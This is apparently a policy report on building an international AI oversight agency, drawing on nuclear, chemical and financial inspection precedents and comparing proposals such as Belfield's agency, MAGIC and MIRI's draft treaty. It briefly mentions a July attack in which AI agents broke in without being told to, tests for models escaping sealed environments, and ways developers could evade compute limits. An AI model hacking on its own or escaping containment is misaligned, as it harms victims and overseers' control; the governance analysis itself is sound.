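IAEA inspectors gave other governments more than ten years' warning before North Korea tested a bomb. Their first inspections there, in 1992, showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused to open two suspect sites, and the agency's board reported it to the Security Council in 1993. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for several years but eventually collapsed. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, and in 2006 it tested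 a bomb.

Inspectors can also lose track of material they have already counted. Before Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that the country had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* (2026). That amount contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and the agency aims to detect the loss of even one within a month. A year after the attacks, it could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, according to the Daily Herald's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*.

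Iran argued in February 2026 that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable, according to the IAEA (2026). Fighting stopped all inspections there that month, and by early June the agency had carried out only one, at the Bushehr power station. Governments that fear an attack might also be reluctant to tell inspectors where their AI data centres are, because an enemy could use that information to choose targets.

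### Inspections between the superpowers

The IAEA's compulsory inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to inspect above all the United States and China, whose position in AI is closer to that of the nuclear powers. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are therefore a better precedent in some ways.

The first treaty limiting US and Soviet nuclear arsenals, in 1972, relied on satellites to check compliance because the Soviet Union thought inspectors would spy. In 1987 the two countries banned medium-range missiles and agreed to inspect each other's bases. Each could also station up to 30 monitors outside one of the other's missile factories to check departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Under a later treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile under a soft cover that hid their design.

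These arrangements show that rivals can accept inspectors close to their most valuable secrets. However, the inspectors were counting large objects, and the two governments had taken 15 years to move from satellite monitoring to inspections on the ground. The medium-range treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of secretly developing a banned missile.

### Chemical and biological weapons

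The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, gave inspectors wide powers from the start. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects weapons sites and private factories whose products or equipment could help make weapons. It has confirmed the destruction of every stockpile its members declared, the last in the United States in 2023. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the OPCW and the IAEA as the strongest precedents for binding AI rules.

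Any member of the convention can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country. The accused country has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. A government that did so might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and could expect a challenge in return. When evidence of chemical attacks in Syria emerged, the OPCW sent fact-finding missions instead.

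The threat of a challenge inspection may still discourage cheating, though nobody can measure that. An AI agency might do better if its own staff could start an inspection on technical grounds, such as unexplained power use at a data centre, without a government having to make an accusation.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but did not set up an inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989.

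Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating inspections in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. AI companies could make the same argument. Biology also resembles AI in that the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a stolen sample can be multiplied, much as a stolen AI model can be copied.

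### Audits and blacklists

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for air travel and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. It cannot ground an aircraft, but the United States can restrict airlines from countries with poor supervision, and the European Union can ban them, so a country that supervises its airlines poorly can lose business.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, has no treaty. Its members agree on recommendations and review each other's laws and enforcement. It publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and foreign banks then check customers from those countries more carefully or stop dealing with them. To get off a list, a government has to fix its laws and show that it enforces them.

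This approach is quick because governments do not have to ratify anything. IPS Journal cites the FATF as evidence that governments can create a new body fast when they want to. The approach works best on countries that need access to foreign banks. An AI blacklist might hurt a country that imports its chips, but it would put much less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips.

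IPS Journal also describes a useful rule from the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention. Members approve reports on each country by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block criticism of itself. A similar rule for AI would stop a single offender from blocking a bad report, but two allies could still block reports on each other.

### How long did each system take?

| System | Proposal or trigger | First working checks | Approximate time |
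|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Eisenhower's speech, 1953 | Inspections of a few reactors, early 1960s | 8–9 years |
| NPT safeguards | Irish proposal, 1958 | First comprehensive agreement in force, 1972 | 14 years |
| Additional Protocol | Discoveries in Iraq, 1991 | Standard text, 1997, then separate acceptance by each country | At least 6 years |
| US–Soviet ban on medium-range missiles | American proposal, 1981 | Inspections, 1988 | 7 years |
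| Chemical weapons | American draft treaty, 1984 | Inspections, 1997 | 13 years |
| Biological weapons | British proposal, 1968 | None | Still none after 58 years |
| ICAO | Founding convention, 1944 | Compulsory audits, 1999 | 55 years |
| FATF | G7 decision, 1989 | First reviews of members, early 1990s | 2–3 years |

The figure for ICAO is misleading, because governments first called for compulsory audits in 1997 and got them two years later. The treaties that let inspectors into military or industrial sites took much longer. Even after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, governments took six years to agree on the text of the Additional Protocol, although the IAEA already existed and had trained staff.

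### What carries over to AI?

An inspector can count AI chips, and few companies can make them. Belfield finds that each type of nuclear equipment or material under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The sampling method also works for chips. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre were missing, an inspector who checked about 230 at random would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

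Baker concluded that governments could verify limits on very large training runs about as well as they have verified nuclear agreements, if they prepared for it. They would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing company secrets, and they would need to start with a limited inspection system that they could strengthen later, as they did with the IAEA. He roughly estimated that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones or less. He did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, which had an interest in the answer, but he said clearly that the chip-checking methods still needed development. His conclusion applies only to rules on training that uses large numbers of specialised chips.

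Inspectors would find it harder to decide how much computing power is dangerous than how much plutonium is. The physics of a bomb does not change, so 8 kg of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now. The computing power needed for a dangerous model falls as researchers find better training methods, so any limit on it would have to fall too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* warns that an "IAEA for AI" could copy the IAEA's form without its "epistemic foundation", meaning its ability to know what it is measuring.

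An even bigger difference is that model weights can be copied. A theft of plutonium leaves a shortfall in the store's accounts, but a developer whose weights are stolen still has them, and an audit of its files or chips may show nothing wrong. The thief can then make more copies and run them on far fewer chips than it took to train the model. Chips also give off no radiation, so a hidden data centre would not leave the kind of traces that inspectors collect from nuclear sites.

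Belfield answers critics who call AI intangible by arguing that training a frontier model still takes expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity. He is right about training, and this is a good reason to check models before they are finished. But these physical requirements don't help control a model once its weights have leaked or its developer has published them. Belfield also acknowledges that his proposals would make much less sense if developers no longer needed huge data centres.

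Critics also point out that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. This need not prevent inspections, since the IAEA already inspects private power stations and the OPCW inspects private chemical factories, under national laws that require the owners to cooperate. An AI agency would have more trouble finding expertise, because most people who know how to build a frontier model work for the companies it would inspect. Early nuclear inspectors could learn from government scientists who had built the technology.

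In both nuclear technology and AI, civil and dangerous work share equipment. Nuclear inspectors can usually tell the two apart by measuring how enriched the uranium is, but an inspector who only counts AI chips cannot tell whether they are running a hospital's software, training a permitted model or training a forbidden one. One study in Hatz's review therefore suggests making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to distinguish, much as arms control treaties required missiles of different types to look different.

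Governments also agree less about the danger of AI than they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Belfield thought in 2024 that the leading countries already agreed that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing would resolve more of the disagreement. But the American government has since rejected a global regulator, even after the July attack on Hugging Face.

Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. The treaty did not stop either of them from building more weapons. The United States and China might likewise find it easier to keep dangerous AI from criminals and smaller countries than to limit their own developers. Bessent's first proposal in May was a protocol on non-state actors.

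## Who has proposed an international AI agency, and what would it do?

Politicians and researchers have proposed very different kinds of international AI agency. The weakest would write standards and call meetings, while the strongest would be the only organisation in the world allowed to build advanced AI. The proposal with the most political support, made by the leaders of Finland and Norway in September 2026, is also one of the vaguest.

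### The leaders' call of September 2026

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched their appeal at the UN's headquarters in New York on 21 September. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they and 20 other leaders made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, including compulsory testing before release, and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
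- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and to evaluations it can trust.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

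The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the official count in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included both Finland's president and its prime minister, European Commission head Ursula von der Leyen, and the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Hindustan Times (2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing.

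The signatories therefore govern almost none of the companies that would have to slow down. Some signatories have indirect influence. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the European Commission can restrict AI models sold in Europe. But no signatory could order a laboratory in California or Hangzhou to stop a training run.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call on the day of its launch and urged UN members to explore the new institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that five days earlier he had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside climate change and deepening inequality. His support does not commit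 any government, and his term ends on 31 December, so most of the work would fall to his successor.

The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* observed that the leaders did not explicitly ask anyone to slow down. Their third request is also weaker than it may look. An institution could "enable" verification just by publishing methods for governments to use. It would bring states together only after a model had crossed a threshold, and it would have no stated power to act. By then the model would exist, and someone could steal it or its developer could use it to build the next one.

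According to A News, Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, which goes further than the text does. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, published by cash.ch, described it as a body that would set binding standards and carry out checks. These readings of the sentence differ enough that the governments that signed it may also disagree about what it means.

The call left most of the hard choices open, including the thresholds, who would measure them, and the institution's membership, voting rules, budget and powers over companies. Loose wording probably made the call easier to sign, as it did for the employees' letter in July.

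The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch thought the leaders were too timid. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told cash.ch that society was losing control of companies rather than of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years while those companies carried on. He wanted the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions.

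Spielkamp is right that governments can do this sooner, and they can do it while they negotiate. But hacking laws usually require intent, which would be hard to prove in a case like the July attack, where nobody had told the agents to break in. They also punish harm that has already happened and would not limit how fast a careful company develops its models.

### What has happened since September?

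Nine more countries soon joined the call, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*. By late October, more than 30 states and the European Commission supported it, Deschide.md's *Maia Sandu convoacă Consiliul Național de Securitate* reported.

On 28 October Stubb and Støre held an online meeting with leaders from 31 countries. They discussed how every country could trust the safety of frontier models, and how to draw up principles that all states could accept and developers could apply. Støre afterwards reported a consensus that governments could not ignore the warnings about AI. Experts from interested countries will now study ways to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. The proposal now has a working group but is still far from treaty negotiations.

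Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most practical suggestion, a pilot scheme for interested countries to securely share reports of AI incidents, including near misses. Airlines and aviation authorities already study near misses this way. A pilot would not need a treaty, but many of the worst incidents start inside American companies, and Singapore cannot make those companies report them.

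President Maia Sandu of Moldova came to the meeting while her country was under a large cyberattack that AI had probably made easier. She asked for states to cooperate so that countries could get defensive tools and expertise. A small country may care more about getting help against AI-assisted attacks than about how fast OpenAI trains its next model. An agency that offered such help would attract members more easily.

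France and Britain have also pursued initiatives. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, to support a joint declaration. The developers promised to disclose known risks and to have ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations are to cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory will list non-sensitive results. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable and no penalties. According to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026), the participants also pledged to share warnings about serious incidents.

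Stubb backed the Paris declaration, which partly meets the first two requests in his own call. Companies that build frontier models signed the declaration but not his call. However, a company's promise to be able to interrupt a model gives governments no say in when the company does so.

Three days later Britain and Norway signed a statement on AI cooperation in Oslo. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* sets out plans for Britain's AI Security Institute to share testing methods with its Norwegian counterpart, and for the two governments to look for ways their international initiatives could reinforce each other. The statement is not binding, though the ministers hope to follow it with a more specific memorandum, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026). So Britain is willing to work with one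 of the call's two founders, though it did not sign the call at its launch.

### What jobs could an agency do?

Researchers had been classifying the possible roles of such an agency for years before the leaders' call. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) described four possible institutions. A commission would build scientific consensus about frontier AI, and a governance organisation would set standards, help countries meet them and perhaps monitor compliance. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would develop advanced systems and spread access to them, and an "AI Safety Project" would bring researchers together to make such systems safer.

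Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos (2023) used finer categories in *International AI Institutions*, a review of the existing proposals. They found seven functions:

- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilising crises and responding to emergencies
- carrying out joint research
- distributing benefits and access

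The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue already cover the first two functions. Stubb and Støre's institution would coordinate standards, help verify compliance and convene states in an emergency. Their call also mentions fair access to AI's benefits. None of this work requires the institution to build AI itself.

The designs differ most clearly in who can stop a dangerous project. Suppose a company in Canada plans to train a model on 100,000 chips for 100 days, using about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, as in the first section's example. Suppose also that Canada belongs to an agency with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which Belfield described in 2024 as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

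If governments created only what the September call describes, the company might not have to tell anyone before it started training. Independent evaluators would test the finished model before release. If they found that it had crossed a capability threshold, the institution would call the member states to a meeting. Canada could stop the run at any point under its own laws, but none of the other governments at the meeting could.

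### A body that certifies national regulators

Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues (2023) proposed a stronger system in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies. A country would earn its certificate by regulating its own developers to an agreed standard. The idea comes partly from ICAO's audits of aviation regulators and FATF's reviews of money-laundering laws.

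The Canadian company would apply to a Canadian regulator, which would approve the run or refuse it. The organisation might never hear about the run. Its auditors would periodically check whether the regulator had enough staff, examined risks properly and enforced its decisions. If they found that it was approving dangerous projects, the organisation could withdraw Canada's certificate. Other members would then refuse to import products made with Canadian AI, and could also stop selling Canada specialised AI chips.

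This design has three advantages. A company would show its secrets only to its own government, the organisation could manage with a fairly small staff because it would audit a few dozen regulators instead of every training run, and governments already accept a similar system for aircraft.

However, the punishment would come too late to affect a 100-day training run, because the auditors might not visit until after the model was finished. The system would therefore depend on Canada's regulator fearing that the country would lose its certificate. Customs officers would also struggle to enforce the import ban, because a car or a medicine looks the same whether or not somebody designed it with a forbidden model. A country that lost its certificate might challenge the ban under World Trade Organization rules.

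The threat to shut out a country's AI products is also weakest against the United States, which has the most frontier developers. Members could shut out Canadian products without much hardship, but shutting out American ones would be very expensive because members' businesses and governments use them every day. The design also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a project beyond the organisation's reach by giving it to the armed forces.

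### An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA

Belfield's International AI Agency would also rely on national regulators, whose rules it would harmonise and monitor. It differs from the certification body mainly in that it might eventually inspect data centres. Belfield would build it in five phases:

1. Government institutes carry out the first evaluations of frontier models.
2. The institutes develop their international network.
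3. Governments use the AI summits to develop safeguards.
4. The agency begins to monitor whether countries comply with the safeguards.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

The first two phases are under way, although China does not belong to the network of institutes. The third has hardly started, because the summits have produced only voluntary pledges. The experts following up on the October meeting could take on some of that work. Belfield's order makes sense politically, since each phase requires a little more of governments than the one before. It also means the agency would have to trust what governments told it until the last phase.

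In his scheme, the Canadian company would at first only have to notify its regulator before training began. As models became more dangerous, it would have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the training run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power stations already do. Later, the run might need the regulator's approval, as some risky biological experiments and rocket launches do.

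The international agency would check whether Canada was applying these rules. Once inspections began, it could compare its findings in the data centre with the company's declarations. But only Canada could approve or halt the run. If the Canadian government protected a company that broke the rules, Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would stop the country from importing advanced chips. This would hurt the company's next project more than the current one, because the 100,000 chips would already be in Canada.

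The IAEA similarly checks what happens to nuclear material but does not decide whether a country may build a reactor. People who want an "IAEA for AI" to approve or forbid training runs are therefore asking for a more powerful body than the IAEA. OpenAI's leaders suggested such a body in 2023, an authority that could restrict deployment.

The agency's workload might be manageable. Belfield thought international rules could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies, each doing one or two frontier training runs a year. The total would be 5 to 20 runs a year, far fewer than the number of sites the IAEA visits. His estimate may already be too low. Google released four frontier models in about a month this autumn, though several may have come from the same training run.

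Belfield also wanted the agency to promote AI research and share its benefits, so that countries without frontier developers would gain something by joining. A similar dual role helped the IAEA win support for inspections, but this dual role could put an AI agency under pressure to approve the technology it was supposed to restrain.

### A joint laboratory

Other researchers want governments to build advanced AI together. They often cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where countries share equipment that none wanted to pay for alone.

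The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues described would leave companies free to build their own models. Its researchers would need a lot of computing power and access to the companies' latest models. The Canadian company would tell its own regulator about the run and continue without orders from the project. The project might help the company indirectly by finding safety methods it could use. But Ho and colleagues worried that the project could draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they were most useful, and that companies might not want to share their models.

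Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023) proposed a much more drastic version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The consortium would develop advanced AI in a highly secure laboratory. Its members would ban everyone else from developing it and would share the benefits among themselves. Companies could still make narrow systems, such as a program that reads medical scans.

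The Canadian company could not legally carry out its training run under this system. If it tried, the Canadian government would have to stop it. The company could suggest the project to the consortium, which would decide whether to train such a model itself.

MAGIC would do more than the other designs to end the race, because its members would have no rival developers to overtake. It could slow development by waiting. But frontier development would then depend on one organisation. If its managers misjudged a model, no other frontier laboratory could easily challenge their results. A government that gained control of the consortium would also control the world's most powerful AI.

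Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis deliberately left aside the hardest parts of the ban, which are getting governments to agree to it and enforcing it. The United States would have to close or take over the most advanced work of several of its most valuable companies, and China would have to do the same. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan even though it did not yet have a bomb to give up.

Money would be another obstacle. CERN spends well over a billion Swiss francs a year, which is little by the standards of frontier AI. Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need data centres using 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people, and total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. A laboratory meant to pace AI development would not need to build that fast, but it would still need enough computing power to study the models it was trying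 to make safe.

### A partnership led by the United States

Belfield proposed a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies as an alternative to a global laboratory. He argued that it would be more legitimate and secure than leaving frontier AI to large technology companies or to one country. The partners would agree on a pilot project, run it, and gradually increase their investment based on what they learned. They would then bring in the remaining frontier projects and, finally, seek agreements with adversaries.

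Little would change for the Canadian company during the pilot, and it would still deal with its own regulator. Once the partnership began absorbing other projects, the company would probably have to do its run inside the partnership or give it up. The partnership's governing board would decide, and the United States would have the most influence if it provided most of the money and chips.

An alliance could start without waiting for China or a UN vote. It would also give the partners control over training runs, whereas the certification body and the inspectorate would leave that control to each country. But Belfield designed the alliance to build frontier AI, and it would slow development only if the partners chose to.

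The main difficulty is the effect on China. American companies would stop competing with each other and combine against their Chinese rivals, which could lead Beijing to spend more on catching up. Belfield thought a partnership of many countries would be less threatening than a purely American project, and he may be right. But China would enter the plan only at the end, when the partnership might already be far ahead. Beijing would probably like those terms even less than an equal pause now.

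| Design | Main members | A precedent for voting | A precedent for funding | Power over the Canadian company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification body | As many countries as possible | ICAO, whose elected council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote | Dues from member states | None directly |
| Inspectorate | Countries with large data centres | IAEA, with a 35-country board | Dues based mainly on national income | Inspection, as far as Canadian law allows |
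| MAGIC | Every country able to train advanced AI, if the ban is to work | CERN, where each member has one vote | Contributions based on national income | Canada must ban its run |
| US-led partnership | The United States and its allies | Intelsat, where votes followed investment | Investment by governments and companies | May absorb its frontier work |

### Should it be a UN body or a small club?

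A UN advisory group that Guterres set up in 2023 considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one yet in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. It added that governments might need an institution with power to monitor and enforce rules if the risks became more serious.

A UN body would give every country a place in the discussion, including those that will suffer from AI accidents without having caused them. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them. In her view, the UN could at least give the rest of the world some say. But Tony Oweke, the former Kenyan adviser, said any larger role for the UN would require convincing the American government to trust it, which he called "an extremely uphill task".

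A small group of countries could move faster. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) started with 16 members, set its standards within a year and now has about 40. But it began with the countries that had the largest banks. The closest equivalent in AI would begin with the United States and China. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that begins with those two countries.

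Stubb and Støre have gathered almost the opposite group, mostly countries with little frontier AI of their own. It can run Wong's pilot, develop common tests and prepare a draft for when the United States and China want one. It cannot impose a slowdown without them. An agreement between those two governments would do more for pacing than signatures from dozens of other countries.

Countries may also split into rival groups. The United States has joined neither China's World AI Cooperation Organization nor the leaders' call. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, so countries do not yet have to choose between them. If the two groups wrote conflicting standards, a developer could build its data centres wherever the rules were weakest.

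### One agency or several?

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined whether to centralise AI governance in *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020). They thought a single body would have more political weight and require less effort from governments, because small countries cannot send experts to a dozen forums. But it might be slow and hard to reform, and governments tend to weaken strict rules when they want every country to join. They concluded that a poorly designed central agency could be worse than a scattered system.

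Some of the jobs also conflict with each other. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics said it was too soft on the industry, and Congress split it up in 1974. An AI agency that built its own models would have a similar problem, because its inspectors would be judging the agency's competitors. If the inspectors accused a government of cheating, that government might also stop trusting the agency's scientists to write neutral reports.

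Inspection and standard-setting fit together better, because inspectors soon learn which rules they can check. The existing UN panel could keep the scientific work and Wong's group could handle incident reports, while a new agency set standards and verified compliance. This division would also follow the leaders' request to build on what exists.

### Who should vote?

Suppose an agency has 30 members, and two of them host all the frontier developers. If each member had one vote and a simple majority decided, 16 countries with no frontier developers could halt every large training run in the two hosts. Neither host would be likely to join on those terms. If only the hosts voted, they could agree to speed up development, and the other 28 members could not block it even though an accident might harm them too.

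Governments could instead give more votes to members that contribute more, as Intelsat did. The United States and its partners created this international satellite organisation in 1964. The American member began with 61 per cent of the votes, but important decisions also needed support from other members holding at least another 12.5 per cent. The American share fell as more countries joined and invested. Votes based on computing power would heavily favour the United States and reward countries for building the data centres that the AI agency was trying to limit.

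A double majority is another compromise. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, governments can tighten existing limits on harmful chemicals by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developed countries and a majority of developing ones. The new limits bind every member, even those that voted against them, without a new treaty. A similar rule would help an AI agency, whose thresholds would need frequent changes. It could require a majority of all members and a majority of the hosts. But with only two hosts, a majority would mean both, so each would have a veto.

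A single veto stops the Canadian run if the members have to vote to approve it, but lets it continue if they have to vote to halt it. Even a successful vote to halt it could come after the 100 days are over.

An AI agency could adapt the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for blocking challenge inspections. Its technical staff could order a short halt, which would stand unless a large majority of members voted to lift it. Governments that host frontier developers would probably resist this rule more than any other, because their companies would lose time whenever the staff raised a false alarm.

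## What exactly would an agreement limit?

Before governments could vote on halting the Canadian company's training run, they would need a rule for deciding which runs are too dangerous. The rule could limit the computing power or chips used to train a model, what the finished model can do, who may use it, or the research that makes better models possible. Each of these limits leaves gaps, so the more detailed proposals combine several.

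### Computing power and chips

A limit on training compute takes effect before a dangerous model exists. Developers plan a large run months ahead and know roughly how many operations it will need, so a regulator can ask for that number in advance. The limit works best for general-purpose models, which have so far taken enormous amounts of compute to train, and it can miss small, specialised ones. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since revoked, required developers to report most models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

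Governments would also have to agree on which computing counts towards a model's total. Developers usually begin with pretraining and go on to post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, reason or use tools. If each stage counted separately, a developer could exceed any limit by splitting the training into stages that each stayed under it. A developer could also use a large older model to write the training material for a small new one, and the new model's total would then omit much of the computing.

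A limit on how many chips anyone may keep together makes the compute limit harder to break in secret. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A thousand of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. Sixteen would need about five years, and the 100,000 chips in the Canadian data centre about seven hours. A government that wants to prevent secret runs of 10^24 FLOP therefore has to know about every group of a thousand chips, but it can probably ignore groups of 16.

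Someone could get around a chip limit by linking many small groups of chips over the internet, though training that way is slower and harder. The limit would also burden people who are not training anything dangerous, such as scientists who use the same chips to forecast the weather.

Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a much coarser limit, on how many gigawatts of new data centres the United States and China may build. Satellites can spot buildings that large. It predicts that share prices would fall, but argues that a fall now would do less damage than a later crash. A gigawatt can run roughly 700,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about an hour. The deal would slow the growth of the largest training runs, but anyone could still train a frontier model in existing data centres.

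### Capabilities and deployment

A limit on measured capabilities comes closest to addressing the danger itself. Governments could, for example, forbid a company to continue training any model that can escape from a sealed test environment. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and someone may steal the model before testers discover what it can do. Testers may also miss an ability that appears only when the model has more time or better tools.

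OpenAI's plan of November 2026 builds on an essay that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November. According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), he wanted developers to agree on measures of progress and on how much their monitoring had to improve before they crossed each threshold. OpenAI favours perplexity as the measure. Developers track it throughout training and can predict it fairly well from smaller runs, so a regulator could stop a run midway. But perplexity is a poor guide to whether a model can do a specific harmful task, such as breaking into a bank.

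Limits on deployment are the most familiar kind, because governments already keep unsafe medicines and aircraft off the market. They matter most for open-weight models, since a developer cannot recall a file that others have copied. They would also have to apply inside the company to cover a test like OpenAI's in July. Such a rule would have some precedent among developers, since Anthropic has already delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times.

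### Research and its publication

Governments could also restrict research into cheaper training or more capable models, or at least stop people from publishing it. A publication ban would slow the spread of new methods to smaller developers and other countries. It would have little effect on the leading companies, which already keep many of their best methods secret.

Secrecy is also hard to enforce in a country that strongly protects free speech. In 1979 the American government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

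A ban on capability research would also cover some safety research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce better-rated ones. The technique came partly from researchers who wanted AI to do what people intend, but it also helped make ChatGPT useful enough to sell.

### Should the limit apply now or only after a trigger?

A standing limit forbids certain training runs from the day an agreement takes effect. A conditional limit lets developers continue until an event specified in the agreement, such as a model failing a test for dangerous capabilities.

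Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Developers above a threshold of training compute would have to accept audits of their models, information security and governance. The international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The Canadian company could therefore go ahead with its run, under audit, unless the network ordered it to stop. This would be a big change for the network, which today only compares testing methods and does not include China.

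Governments that disagree about the danger could still sign the same conditional treaty. A government that thinks AI is safe would expect the pause never to happen, so it would see little to lose by signing, while a worried government would get a commitment before the emergency. But negotiators would still argue about what should trigger the pause, and a government whose company was ahead would have a strong incentive to deny that the company's model had triggered it.

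The other weakness of a conditional treaty is timing. If dangerous abilities appeared suddenly, the pause would begin only after a model with those abilities existed. Although the treaty would let governments put off halting AI development, they would still have to do most of the preparation beforehand, because they could hardly get inspectors, laws and chip records ready in the few weeks when these were needed.

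### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) prefers a standing limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the articles of a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It defines superintelligence for this purpose as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues presented a version with the same main limits at a conference in 2026.

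The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would run the agreement from day to day. Scher and colleagues want almost every other country to join. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries stopped, they expect someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Taiwan, where most AI chips come from, could declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

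| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned unless the technical body grants an exception |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ban has a low threshold. The Canadian company's run would exceed it 350 times, and European law presumes that a model poses systemic risks only above 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. People could keep using these models but could not retrain them heavily. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model needs and they wanted a margin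 for better training methods. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had, so navies had to scrap dozens of large warships.

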